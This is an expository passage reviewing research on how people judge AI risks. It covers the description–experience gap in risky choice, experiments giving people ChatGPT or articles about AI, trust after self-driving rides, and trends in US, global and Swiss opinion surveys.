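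### Two ways to learn about the same gamble

In the description set-up, participants see every possible payoff of two options, with its probability, and choose one option. In the experience set-up, they see two unlabelled buttons, and each click draws one payoff at random from the option behind that button. They can click as often as they like without winning or losing anything, and then pick one option to play once for real money.

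Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, split 100 students in Israel evenly between the two set-ups and gave each student three of six such problems, so 25 students faced each problem in each set-up. One problem offered a choice between losing 3 points, worth two cents each, for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise losing nothing. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure loss. Of the students who read these odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking.

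Experience can also make people more cautious. When the students could either win 3 points for sure or take a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of those who read the odds gambled, but only 20% of those who clicked did. In both problems, the students who clicked chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its probability warranted. If chatbot use works the same way, it should lead people to give too little weight to AI's rare benefits as well as its rare harms.

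Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Later experiments found smaller gaps. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, put the average at 18.7 points when people choose between a risky option and a safe one, and at 7 points when both options are risky. They took these figures from Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), whose *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. (Its own summary gives 20.2 and 7.5 points.)

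Unlike participants in this set-up, a chatbot user lives with the result of every attempt while still learning. A variant of the experiment reproduces this condition by paying out real money on every click. Hertwig and Wulff report gaps of 22.7 and 7.9 points for that variant, so free exploration does not produce the effect.

Which of the two averages applies to AI depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to let a chatbot draft a letter has the fairly safe alternative of writing it herself. A country deciding how fast to adopt AI has no safe alternative, since holding back also carries risks, such as slower medical research. The smaller gap is therefore probably the better guide to opinions about AI and society. Wulff and colleagues suggest that it is smaller because both options can contain rare outcomes, whose effects may partly cancel out.

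### Why the choices differ

People in the experience set-up stop exploring early. The students in the 2004 study clicked a median of 15 times per problem, counting both buttons. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of missing it in all of n draws is

chance of never seeing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an outcome has a 1% probability, about 61% of people who draw 50 times (0.99⁵⁰) would never see it and so would not know that it exists.

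Small samples also mislead because people who do see a rare outcome often see it less frequently than its probability predicts. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% outcome, so seeing it twice would match its probability. On average, 285 of them see it twice, 323 see it more often, and 392 see it once or never.

What the students happened to see had a large effect on their choices. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students who clicked saw the loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. The other 13 saw it at least as often as its odds implied, and only 6 of them (46%) gambled. That share is not far from the 36% among students who read the odds, though the groups are tiny.

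Recent draws also seemed to count for more than early ones. The researchers split each student's draws into two halves and checked which option had paid better in each. The second half predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half only 59%. Favoring recent draws makes rare outcomes matter even less, since a rare outcome probably hasn't happened lately. But Wulff and colleagues found the pattern only in experiments where participants decided when to stop, not in those where the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People may stop once they make up their minds after a run of draws, in which case the last draws would match the choice even if nobody had forgotten the early ones.

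Experience can also lead people to overestimate a risk. Hertwig and Wulff describe the "hot-stove effect", named after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. A lawyer whose chatbot invents a court case in her first week may stop using it and never find out how often it gets cases right.

The other half of the explanation concerns people who read the odds. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people give small stated probabilities more weight than they deserve. Tversky and Kahneman's standard formula for the weight of a probability p is

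w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ were 1, every probability's weight would equal the probability itself. In 1992 they estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. A stated 1% chance then has a weight of 0.060 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.055, so it counts as if it were 5.5%. For losses they estimated 0.69, which gives the same 1% chance a weight of about 0.04.

These weights describe people's choices rather than their beliefs. Someone who pays too much to insure against a 1% risk may know that the risk is 1%. Polls about AI mostly ask what people believe or feel, so the formula applies less directly to them than to gambles.

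### What remains when the samples are accurate

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar doubted that experience changes how people think about risk. In *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* (2006), they reanalyzed the students' original data, replacing the true odds with the frequencies each student had actually seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, about as well as the choices of students who had read the odds. In their own experiment with 46 students, people's estimates of the odds closely tracked the frequencies they had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. On this view, people who learn from experience reason about risk in the same way as people who read the odds, but from different evidence.

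This objection is partly right. Wulff and colleagues agree that unrepresentative samples are the largest single cause of the gap. But they collected experiments that had reduced or removed the problem, for example by requiring many draws or by making the frequencies match the stated odds exactly. The gap still averaged 14.8 points in these experiments, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. The cause of the remaining gap is unsettled. Of the analyses that estimated how much weight people give to rare outcomes they have experienced, 12 found too little weight and 14 found too much.

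Rare outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because a gap also appears without them. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, let people choose between 20 points for sure and an even chance of 40 points or nothing, once as a gain and once as a loss. When the points were losses, people gambled less after learning from experience than when they read the odds, whereas the students facing a rare loss in 2004 had gambled more after learning from experience.

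Experience should make people complacent mainly about rare failures, but many of a chatbot's faults are common. A user who finds mistakes in half of its answers might become more cautious than someone who has only read about that error rate.

How people remember odds may also contribute to the gap. In *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked participants to estimate a gamble's chance of winning both as a percentage and as a count. After learning the odds from experience, participants were more accurate with counts. To learn how reliable people find their chatbots, pollsters might therefore do better to ask how many of the last 20 answers were wrong than to ask for a percentage.

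### Which AI risks fit the pattern

Chatbot use gives people a large sample of frequent, immediate and personal outcomes, while news about AI tends to describe rare or future ones. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in one answer out of 5,000, a user who asked it ten medical questions a day would have about a 48% chance (0.9998³⁶⁵⁰) of getting no dangerous answers among the 3,650 she read in a year. With a million such users, the chatbot would give about 2,000 dangerous answers a day, so journalists would always have cases to report. After a year, about half of the users could truthfully say that the chatbot had never put them at risk, even if every news story about the victims was true.

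The calculation assumes that users recognise a dangerous answer when they get one. A person who doesn't know that a dose is too high will remember the answer as helpful. Slow harms are hard to notice too. Hertwig and Wulff point to smokers, most of whom go through a long initial period with no sign of lung cancer. If relying on a chatbot gradually weakened people's writing, they would probably notice only the benefits in the first months.

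Job loss across an economy is absent from a user's sample rather than rare in it, because her conversations with a chatbot don't show her who is losing work elsewhere. In the formula, p is zero, so her probability of never encountering it, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 1 however large n becomes.

The distinction leads to different predictions. If a harm is rare but visible, people who use AI more should encounter it more often, and their opinions should become more accurate. If they never encounter the harm, they should learn nothing about it from heavier use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's results on jobs and privacy fit the second prediction. Its results on medical research do not, because heavy users and non-users differed most on that topic.

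News reports also differ from the description set-up because they seldom state odds. A report that AI could eliminate many entry-level office jobs usually gives readers no probability to overweight. It may still raise their estimates in other ways. Hertwig and Wulff note that a danger seems more likely when a warning lists its forms separately, such as asthma attacks, lung cancer and heart disease instead of "health risks". Imagining an event can also make it seem more probable. An article that moves from layoffs to faked videos to autonomous weapons could increase worry in both ways. These effects concern beliefs rather than choices, so they are more relevant to polls than the weighting curve is.

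Nobody has experienced AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, and even experts have no reliable odds to report. Hertwig and Wulff write that research on the gap is "mute" about situations with neither experience nor a description of the probabilities. Pew's questions about the next 20 years, which cover both society and the respondent's own life, come close to that situation.

### People who use chatbots and also read the news

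Most of these experiments compare people who only read the odds with people who learn them only by sampling outcomes. Many chatbot users do both. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, ran two experiments in which participants read about one option and sampled the other. Participants weighed the payoffs and probabilities of the two options in the same way and didn't favour either. Someone comparing her usual chatbot with a new one she has only read about is in a similar position, so she may judge the two more evenly than the older experiments suggest.

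When a user reads about the dangers of a chatbot she already uses, the description and her experience concern the same thing. Hertwig and Wulff report that experience then often takes precedence, and that people sometimes ignore the description altogether. A warning also has more influence at the start than after a run of safe experiences, which is one reason workers disregard safety rules they have broken many times without injury. If this applies to AI, people who read about a chatbot's dangers before first using it should be more worried than equally heavy users who read about them a year after starting. A panel study could check this by recording when people started using the chatbot.

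Experience clearly doesn't override everything people hear about AI, since most Americans who used it daily were still worried about it in Gallup's 2026 survey. Either the news still influences them despite hundreds of useful conversations, or they worry about things unrelated to those conversations. The second explanation is more plausible for worries about jobs, and it resembles the impersonal impact hypothesis.

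Searches of the research literature found no experiment testing the description–experience gap in attitudes toward AI. The nearest is *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), which compared AI advice based on information selected by an algorithm, human experts or both. Users said they preferred the combined method, followed by the experts' selection and then the algorithm's. Other users, each randomly assigned one method, relied on the advice equally regardless of the method. This shows that what people say about AI advice can differ from how they use it, but the study didn't compare reading about a risk with experiencing it.

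A direct test would be fairly easy to run with three randomly assigned groups. The first would be told that an AI assistant makes a serious error in 5% of tasks. The second would be told nothing and would do 60 tasks with the assistant, which would make exactly three serious errors and flag each one afterwards. The third would get both the statistic and the tasks. Everyone would then say whether they would use the assistant at work and what they expect AI to do to society. If the second group were more willing to use the assistant than the first but just as pessimistic about society, the difference between learning by description and by experience would help explain favourable firsthand reports but not general attitudes. Giving people ChatGPT can't settle this, because it varies how much they use the tool rather than how they learn about a particular risk.

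### Making distant risks feel close

People can imagine living through a future policy failure even though they cannot sample one. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested whether AI could help them do so. Their system asks a participant about her life, then writes the opening of a story in which a particular event happens to her. She continues the story while the system suggests short phrases, which she can accept or ignore. The writing takes six or seven minutes.

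The two experiments were about science funding and satellite cybersecurity, not AI policy. In the first, with 1,007 US participants, one group used the machine to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894 participants, one group used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. The researchers compared each of these groups with two others, also randomly assigned. One read an expert-written story on the same issue, and the other used the machine to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

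The table shows how much higher the machine's users scored than each comparison group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

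If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average user of the machine felt closer to the issue than about 64% of the people who read the story. The feeling of closeness rose by nearly the same amount in both experiments. Attitudes changed considerably on satellites but hardly at all on science funding, where even the statistically significant effect could be close to zero.

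The two issues are hard to compare because the researchers asked different attitude questions about each. For science funding, they asked only what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health and how much American science had benefited the respondent, the second of which is hardly a policy question. For satellites, they asked seven questions, including whether respondents would vote against a candidate who had cut cybersecurity funding.

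Ashkinaze and colleagues favour another explanation, that people already had firmer opinions about science funding. News outlets had covered it about 30 times as much as satellite cybersecurity in the preceding two years. In the science experiment, attitudes shifted by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the expert-written story among people who knew little about the issue, and barely shifted among the rest. If that explanation is right, personalised stories about AI would probably change few opinions in a country where people hear about AI every day, although they might still make its risks feel closer.

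The experiments don't show that the risks felt close because of personalisation. In the science experiment, the expert-written story described a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new treatment, while participants who used the machine imagined care they couldn't get. A story about a loss may have more effect than one about a success. The researchers also measured everything immediately after the writing, so nobody knows whether the effects last a week. Some participants found the satellite scenario hard to believe, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

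Writing such a story also differs from sampling a gamble, because the bad event always happens. A participant may learn what a satellite failure would be like, but not how likely it is. Hertwig and Wulff describe a simulator that does show investors the odds. Users draw a fund's possible returns one at a time, at frequencies based on historical data. They judged the fund's chance of a loss more accurately, and put more money into it, than people who read a description of it. A similar simulator for AI and employment would need trustworthy odds of mass layoffs, which nobody has. A vivid story about losing one's own job to AI could narrow the self–society gap by making workers more worried about themselves, without making their estimates more accurate.

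## Experiments that give people AI tools or information about AI

Polls usually find that people who use AI think better of it than people who don't. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) reports a typical result from a survey of US adults in August 2024. Users of generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, had about 1.7 times the odds of expecting a more positive impact from AI, even after adjustment for age, gender, race, education, income, region and political ideology. The paper notes that selection could still explain the result.

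### What random assignment does

Researchers can rule out selection by deciding at random who uses the tool. Suppose 200 people take part in a study, and half of them already like AI. If they choose whether to use the tool, most of those who use it may be people who already like AI. If a coin toss decides, about 50 people who like AI will end up in each group. The groups will also be similar in traits nobody measured. If their attitudes then differ by more than chance would produce, the cause must be something that happened after the coin toss.

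Even after researchers assign people to groups, selection can return if some people refuse the task. *Opting Out of Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,636 people in which 51% of those assigned an AI chatbot avoided the task, compared with 31% of those assigned a search engine and 17% of a control group. Suppose half of the chatbot group already liked AI, and 40% of them skipped the task along with 62% of the rest, which makes 51% overall. Of those who remained, 61% would like AI, even if the chatbot hadn't changed anybody's mind. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing everyone they assigned to each group, including people who skipped the task, provided those people still answer the attitude questions.

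### Using ChatGPT for three work tasks

British adults who used ChatGPT for a few short work tasks became more positive about AI but, on average, no more worried about their own jobs. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports this experiment, run in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age people recruited through YouGov. The researchers encouraged a random 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were and answered questions about a complicated text. They then answered questions about AI, their jobs and government policy. The whole survey took a median of 28 minutes.

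| Outcome | Difference among people assigned to use ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 5 to 8 points more likely to agree |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 5 to 8 points more likely to agree |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 7 to 10 points less likely to agree |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 7 to 10 points less likely to agree |
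| I will probably lose my job to technology | No significant difference |
| I will probably lose my job to someone better with technology | No significant difference |
| The government should ensure training for all who want it | More support |
| The government should ensure a job for all who want one | Slightly more support (borderline significant) |
| The government should ensure a reasonable living for the unemployed | Slightly more support (borderline significant) |
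| Political position | Further left |

The changes in attitudes toward AI were modest. If about half of respondents agree with a statement, the margin of error on each difference is roughly 6 points, so the true effects could be much smaller than those measured or about twice as large.

Haslberger and colleagues base their claim that users are more likely to see AI as good for society on Ipsos's statement about "products and services", which most of Second Raven's respondents judged by AI's effects on individuals. The answers about AI as a threat to humanity are better evidence that using ChatGPT changed people's view of AI as a whole, not just of the tool.

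The results on jobs are less reassuring when broken down by sex and education than they are on average. Haslberger and colleagues found that the share who thought a person with better technological skills would probably replace them rose in some groups and fell in others.

| Group | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8% | 10% |
| Women | 13% | 7% |
| University degree | 11% | 8% |
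| No university degree | 6% | 14% |

The rise among people without a degree was statistically significant, but it is one of many subgroup comparisons, and some of those will look striking by chance. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Fear of losing a job to the technology itself did not change in any of these groups.

### Why users wanted more government training

Users supported limits on AI less than the control group did, but supported government training more. The increase in support for training came entirely from men, whose average rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Men's support for helping the unemployed also rose by about 0.3 points, while women's fell by the same amount. Overall support for this help rose slightly because the sample included more men than women.

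Participants placed themselves further to the left after using a chatbot, but half an hour of use is unlikely to change anyone's ideology. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who had just endorsed left-wing policies wanted to sound consistent. In the abstract of the journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia claim that use strengthens support for "activating" policies, such as training, and don't mention a shift to the left.

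The researchers' explanation for the support is that using ChatGPT made people think of others whose jobs AI might threaten. Users' preferences would then be sociotropic, like those of Kinder and Kiewiet's voters. The experiment gives this only weak support:

- Haslberger and colleagues had not registered the explanation in advance. Their registered predictions were that users would fear more for their own jobs, like AI less and want more social policy, and only the last came true.
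- They did not ask participants whether other people's jobs were at risk.
- When participants wrote in their own words about what matters most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market, users wrote slightly less than the control group about job losses and intervention, and slightly more about AI's limitations. Greater concern for other workers should have had the opposite effect. (The researchers first removed 38 answers that a chatbot had probably written, 37 of them from the ChatGPT group.)

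A simpler possibility is that users discovered a skill worth having and wanted help learning it. That would explain why training gained more support than unemployment benefits, even if users were not concerned about anyone else.

The written answers also suggest why users weren't more worried about their own jobs. Most of them rated ChatGPT as useful, but a person can find it very useful for writing an email and still see that it couldn't replace her. Later models can do far more than the ChatGPT of July 2023, so half an hour with one might be less reassuring now. The researchers expect that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025).

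Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but participants were still a selected sample. They needed to have a ChatGPT account already, because the researchers couldn't build the chatbot into their survey. Most had little experience with it (only 30% used it at least weekly, and 23% never did), but the sample excluded people who distrust chatbots too much to open an account. NORC's advice to win over sceptics by showing them AI's benefits concerns those people, and this experiment didn't test how they would react.

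### Exploring what a chatbot can do

The way people use a chatbot also affects how much their attitudes change. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025), different groups used ChatGPT in different ways over three 20-minute sessions. Using it at all made people more accepting of AI. Guided exploration without a practical goal had an especially strong effect and also encouraged "solutionism", the belief that technology can solve all major problems.

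This fits poorly with the idea that people come to like AI mainly because it saves them time, since practical tasks should then have changed attitudes most. Participants who explored ChatGPT seem to have formed an impression of what AI might do one day, which is closer to a general attitude than to a firsthand report.

Flaßhoff and colleagues warn that such use can produce uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do, so a more favourable attitude isn't necessarily a better-informed one. An hour of guided exploration is somewhat like a product demonstration, in which someone else decides what the audience sees. People who use a chatbot at home or at work choose their own tasks and run into more of its failures.

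Some contact with AI tools seems to change opinions little. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment that gave people on a discussion platform different AI tools, including one that offered feedback and one that made suggestions. Before and after, the researchers asked participants questions such as whether AI can make discussions less polarizing and whether governments or others should regulate it to prevent misuse. On at least one of the questions, none of the four tools had a significant effect. The largest estimated change on that question was 0.23 points, with a margin of error of 0.25. Participants were there to talk to other people, so they may have paid less attention to the AI than someone doing a task with ChatGPT would.

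### Reading about AI advances

Many people form opinions about AI from articles. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) tested how people respond to such articles, using 1,491 US adults from a probability panel in March and April 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read three short texts about either advances in AI or non-AI scientific advances in the same three fields. After each text, they rated how much they trusted the advance on a five-point scale.

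| Field | AI text | Other science text | Trust in AI compared with other science, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What the models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An early-stage mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Dating | Chatbots such as Replika as romantic partners | The role of brain chemicals in romantic love | −1.22 |

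Nikolova and Angrisani write that information about AI "decreases trust", but their experiment can't show a decrease. They did not measure trust before people read the texts or include a group that read nothing. Suppose people would initially have given the cancer-detection algorithm 3.0 out of 5 for trust and the mRNA treatment 3.5, and each text raised trust by half a point. The algorithm would then score 3.5 and the treatment 4.0, so AI would be half a point behind even though reading about it had made people trust it more.

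The paired texts also differ in ways other than whether they involve AI. One describes a chatbot that acts as a girlfriend, a product some readers will find creepy, while its counterpart describes a fact about the brain, the role of oxytocin in love. Even a product without AI, such as a perfume that promised to make people fall in love, would probably get low trust ratings. The two medical texts are the closest match, because both describe ways to fight cancer, and they produced the smallest difference. That difference was close to zero among men (0.03 standard deviations) and about 0.35 among women.

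Participants also rated how well they understood each advance, how afraid and how excited it made them, and whether it could benefit humanity. Together these ratings statistically accounted for about 90% of the trust difference in medicine, 64% in dating and 46% in language. Excitement contributed most in medicine, fear in language and the expected benefit to humanity in dating. But participants gave these ratings along with their trust rating, so someone who disliked the idea of a chatbot girlfriend for some other reason might have rated it worse on everything.

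### Comparing use with reading

The British and American results can't show whether using AI or reading about it has the stronger effect on attitudes, because they rest on different comparisons. The British figures compare people who used AI with people who didn't, whereas Nikolova and Angrisani's American figures on reading compare trust in AI with trust in something else. Using AI improved British attitudes by 5 to 10 percentage points, or 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, since the standard deviation is 50 points when about half of people agree with a statement. Nikolova and Angrisani's differences are larger and in the opposite direction.

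Experiments that inform people about the risks of technology offer a better comparison, at least for the direction of the effect. Haslberger and colleagues describe an experiment by Gallego and colleagues (2022) in which such information increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating workers. By contrast, using ChatGPT reduced support for limiting AI. Haslberger and colleagues also cite studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang (2022), in which information about automation changed people's factual beliefs but not the policies they wanted.

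These results may depend more on what people learned about AI than on how they learned it. Gallego's participants received information about risks, while the British participants found ChatGPT helpful with their work. An article about patients whom AI had helped might well make readers more favourable, and a session in which ChatGPT kept inventing facts might put users off. Haslberger and colleagues suggest an experiment that combines the two methods, in which some people both use AI and read information that conflicts with their experience.

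### Riding in a self-driving vehicle

Unlike a chatbot's mistake in a practice email, a self-driving car's mistake could injure its passengers. In February 2026, only 5% of US adults said they had ever ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), so researchers can still find plenty of people to question before and after a first ride.

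Trust generally rises after people try an AI tool. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) reports on 31 drivers who tried a commercially released automated car in real traffic. Their average trust score rose from 4.84 to 6.12, and their average mistrust score fell from 2.55 to 2.03. The rise and fall were equal to about 1.1 and 0.6 standard deviations of the individual drivers' changes.

Riding in an automated vehicle can increase people's trust in it without clearly making them more willing to use one. In *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, 85 people aged 65 and over trusted an automated shuttle more and were less suspicious of it after riding in it, but their intention to use such vehicles did not change significantly once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In the first two of the study's three phases, the shuttle drove itself for less than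 60% of the trip, so some of the passengers' trust may have been in the human who drove the rest.

By contrast, intention to use rose in *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception*, a 2026 study of an autonomous wheelchair. The increase was about one standard deviation of the individual changes, and perceived safety rose by about half a standard deviation. Ratings of convenience, speed and overall satisfaction did not change significantly, but the confidence intervals imply that the study had only about 20 participants, too few to detect small changes reliably.

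These studies compare the same people before and after a ride, without a randomly assigned control group that didn't ride. Some of the increase could therefore come from relief at arriving safely, or from a wish to please the researchers who arranged the trip.

A safe trip is also poor evidence about the risk of a serious accident. A car that crashed on 9% of its drives would still have about a 5% chance of completing 31 drives safely (0.91³¹). Riders do learn useful things, such as how smoothly the car brakes. But if their trust extends to rare emergencies, they are probably underweighting those emergencies, as people often did with rare events in the experiments on the description–experience gap.

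Higher trust after a ride in a self-driving vehicle does not necessarily mean a change in general attitude. The rider could only guess at her trust beforehand and can now report it from experience, but her views about what self-driving vehicles will do to society may be unchanged or even more negative. A taxi driver might come away convinced that the car drives perfectly and, for that reason, expect it to put her out of work.

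### How much of the user–non-user gap use could explain

The experiments with ChatGPT are evidence that selection does not fully explain why users think better of AI than non-users do. In Annenberg's summer 2026 poll, heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT reduced the share who saw AI as a serious threat to humanity by 7 to 10 points. If the two questions measured the same thing, a single short session would account for roughly 30–40% of the gap between heavy users and non-users.

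The true share of the gap that comes from use could be larger. Many people in the British control group had used ChatGPT before, so the difference between the groups would understate the effect of first use, and months of use might add to that effect. But the share could also be much smaller, because participants answered within minutes of finishing their tasks, and those who had just used ChatGPT could easily guess what the study was about. If the change came mostly from novelty, it would not last with further use, and selection would have to explain most of the gap.

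If the improvement in attitudes seen in the British experiment lasted, general attitudes would move closer to firsthand reports as people used AI more. Yet most daily users in Gallup's American sample were still worried about AI. Either the improvement is small compared with the other things that shape their opinions, or the tools of 2026 do not reassure people as ChatGPT did in 2023.

Haslberger and colleagues' results also don't show how using ChatGPT affects the self–society gap. They asked participants how likely they were to lose their own jobs, but not how many other British workers would lose theirs. They therefore could not test whether people who found ChatGPT useful, and felt no less secure themselves, had become more worried about everyone else.

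## Surveys repeated over time

If using AI permanently improves people's opinion of it, public opinion should improve as use spreads. Google reported this pattern in January 2025 in *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* (Walker, 2025), citing a survey of 21,000 people in 21 countries that Ipsos had conducted for the company the previous autumn. The share who had used generative AI in the past year had risen by 10 points to 48%, and the share more excited than concerned about AI had risen from 50% to 57%.

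Google and Ipsos' *From innovation to application* (2025), the full report on the survey, says that increased use "drove greater excitement". Ipsos had dropped Sweden since the previous survey and added five countries, including Nigeria, one of the most enthusiastic about AI. A footnote gives a smaller increase in excitement, from 50% to 55%, for the 16 countries covered both times.

A year later, use had grown faster than before and excitement had fallen.

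| Autumn survey | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an AI chatbot in the past year, all countries | 38% | 48% | 62% |
| More excited than concerned, all countries | 50% | 57% | 53% |
| Used an AI chatbot in the past year, United States | 20% | 29% | 40% |

Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) says that familiarity with AI "continues to create optimism", citing the finding that 69% of AI users were mainly excited, compared with 29% of non-users. But people who were already excited about AI may have been more likely to start using it, which could explain the difference. The difference also doesn't show that opinion is improving. In the United States, where use had doubled in two years, only 33% were mainly excited.

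The list of countries changed again in 2025, when Ireland and Argentina replaced the Netherlands and Chile, but this can't account for the fall. In the results by country from Ipsos (2026), the 19 countries that stayed in the survey average 54%. If they had also averaged 54% in 2024, that year's overall figure of 57% would have required about 84% of people in the Netherlands and Chile to be mainly excited. The highest figure in any country in 2025 was 80%, in Nigeria.

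Outside the United States, Ipsos surveyed volunteers, so a change in who signs up for online surveys may have caused some of the fall, as well as some of the rise that Google celebrated a year earlier.

### American opinion since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

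| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern rose by 15 points over the whole period, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the December survey ran from December 12 to 18, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew changed the question's wording before that survey and added some telephone interviews after June 2024, so neither change coincides with the jump.

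Few of the newly concerned can have become concerned by using ChatGPT, since only 18% of adults had used it in 2023, as Gottfried and colleagues report. For users alone to account for the 14-point rise, more than three-quarters of them would have had to become mainly concerned within months. News coverage is a more likely cause, as the impersonal impact hypothesis would suggest. By 2026, 44% of adults had used ChatGPT, but concern was back at exactly its 2023 level.

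Ipsos (2026), whose yearly AI Monitor covers 32 countries, likewise found that attitudes shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023 and have changed little since. These trends don't support the idea that wider use improves opinion of AI, but they don't show that it worsens opinion either.

The national figure has stayed level, but since 2023 concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

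Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports answers to a different question, which seemed to support Google's prediction until this year. The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The rise began a year earlier among adults under 30, for whom the share fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

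People soured on AI without coming to see it as less capable. Compared with 2023, the share of Gallup's respondents who said that AI is worse than people fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. But trust in the companies that use AI also fell. The share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly dropped from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. A young worker may believe that AI can do more of her job than it could in 2023 and like it less for that reason.

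Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), from a commercial polling company, describes Americans as "souring on AI" while finding more uses for it. In Japan, however, ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 points in their share of users in a year, and trust in them also rose. Any effect of use on opinion is evidently too weak to outweigh the other differences between the two countries.

### Fresh samples and panels

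A pollster who wants to measure change can question a fresh sample each time or go back to the same people. Fresh samples show only the net change. If 10% of adults go from excited to concerned and another 10% go the other way, the totals stay the same and nobody learns that a fifth of the public changed its mind. A panel study records each of those changes, and can show whether the people who turned against AI were using it. (Pew interviews members of a standing panel, but its published trend compares the totals from each survey, so it reads like a series of fresh samples.)

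Trends by age group are also harder to interpret because the members of each group change as people grow older. About a quarter of the adults who were under 30 in 2026 had been too young for Pew's 2023 survey. If the other three-quarters had kept the opinions that young adults held in 2023, 94% of the newcomers would have had to be mainly concerned about AI to produce the 2026 figure. Many young adults must therefore have changed their minds, though the trend doesn't show which ones.

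People drop out of panels, and those who remain may differ from those who leave. Repeated questioning can also change respondents. Someone who answers questions about ChatGPT in January may notice articles about it in February that she would otherwise have skipped.

### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Most studies of how ChatGPT affected opinion began after its release. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, ten months before the release. They asked a new sample of 1,488 the same questions in July and August 2023.

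Both samples read the same definition of AI, which gave examples such as Siri and facial recognition and told people not to think of film robots. They then judged seven kinds of decision that an AI system might make:

- detecting fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing job applicants to interview
- ending a patient's therapy
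- releasing a prisoner

| Average across the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI decision is not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| An AI decision is definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human and AI should both be involved | 72.1% | 66.7% |

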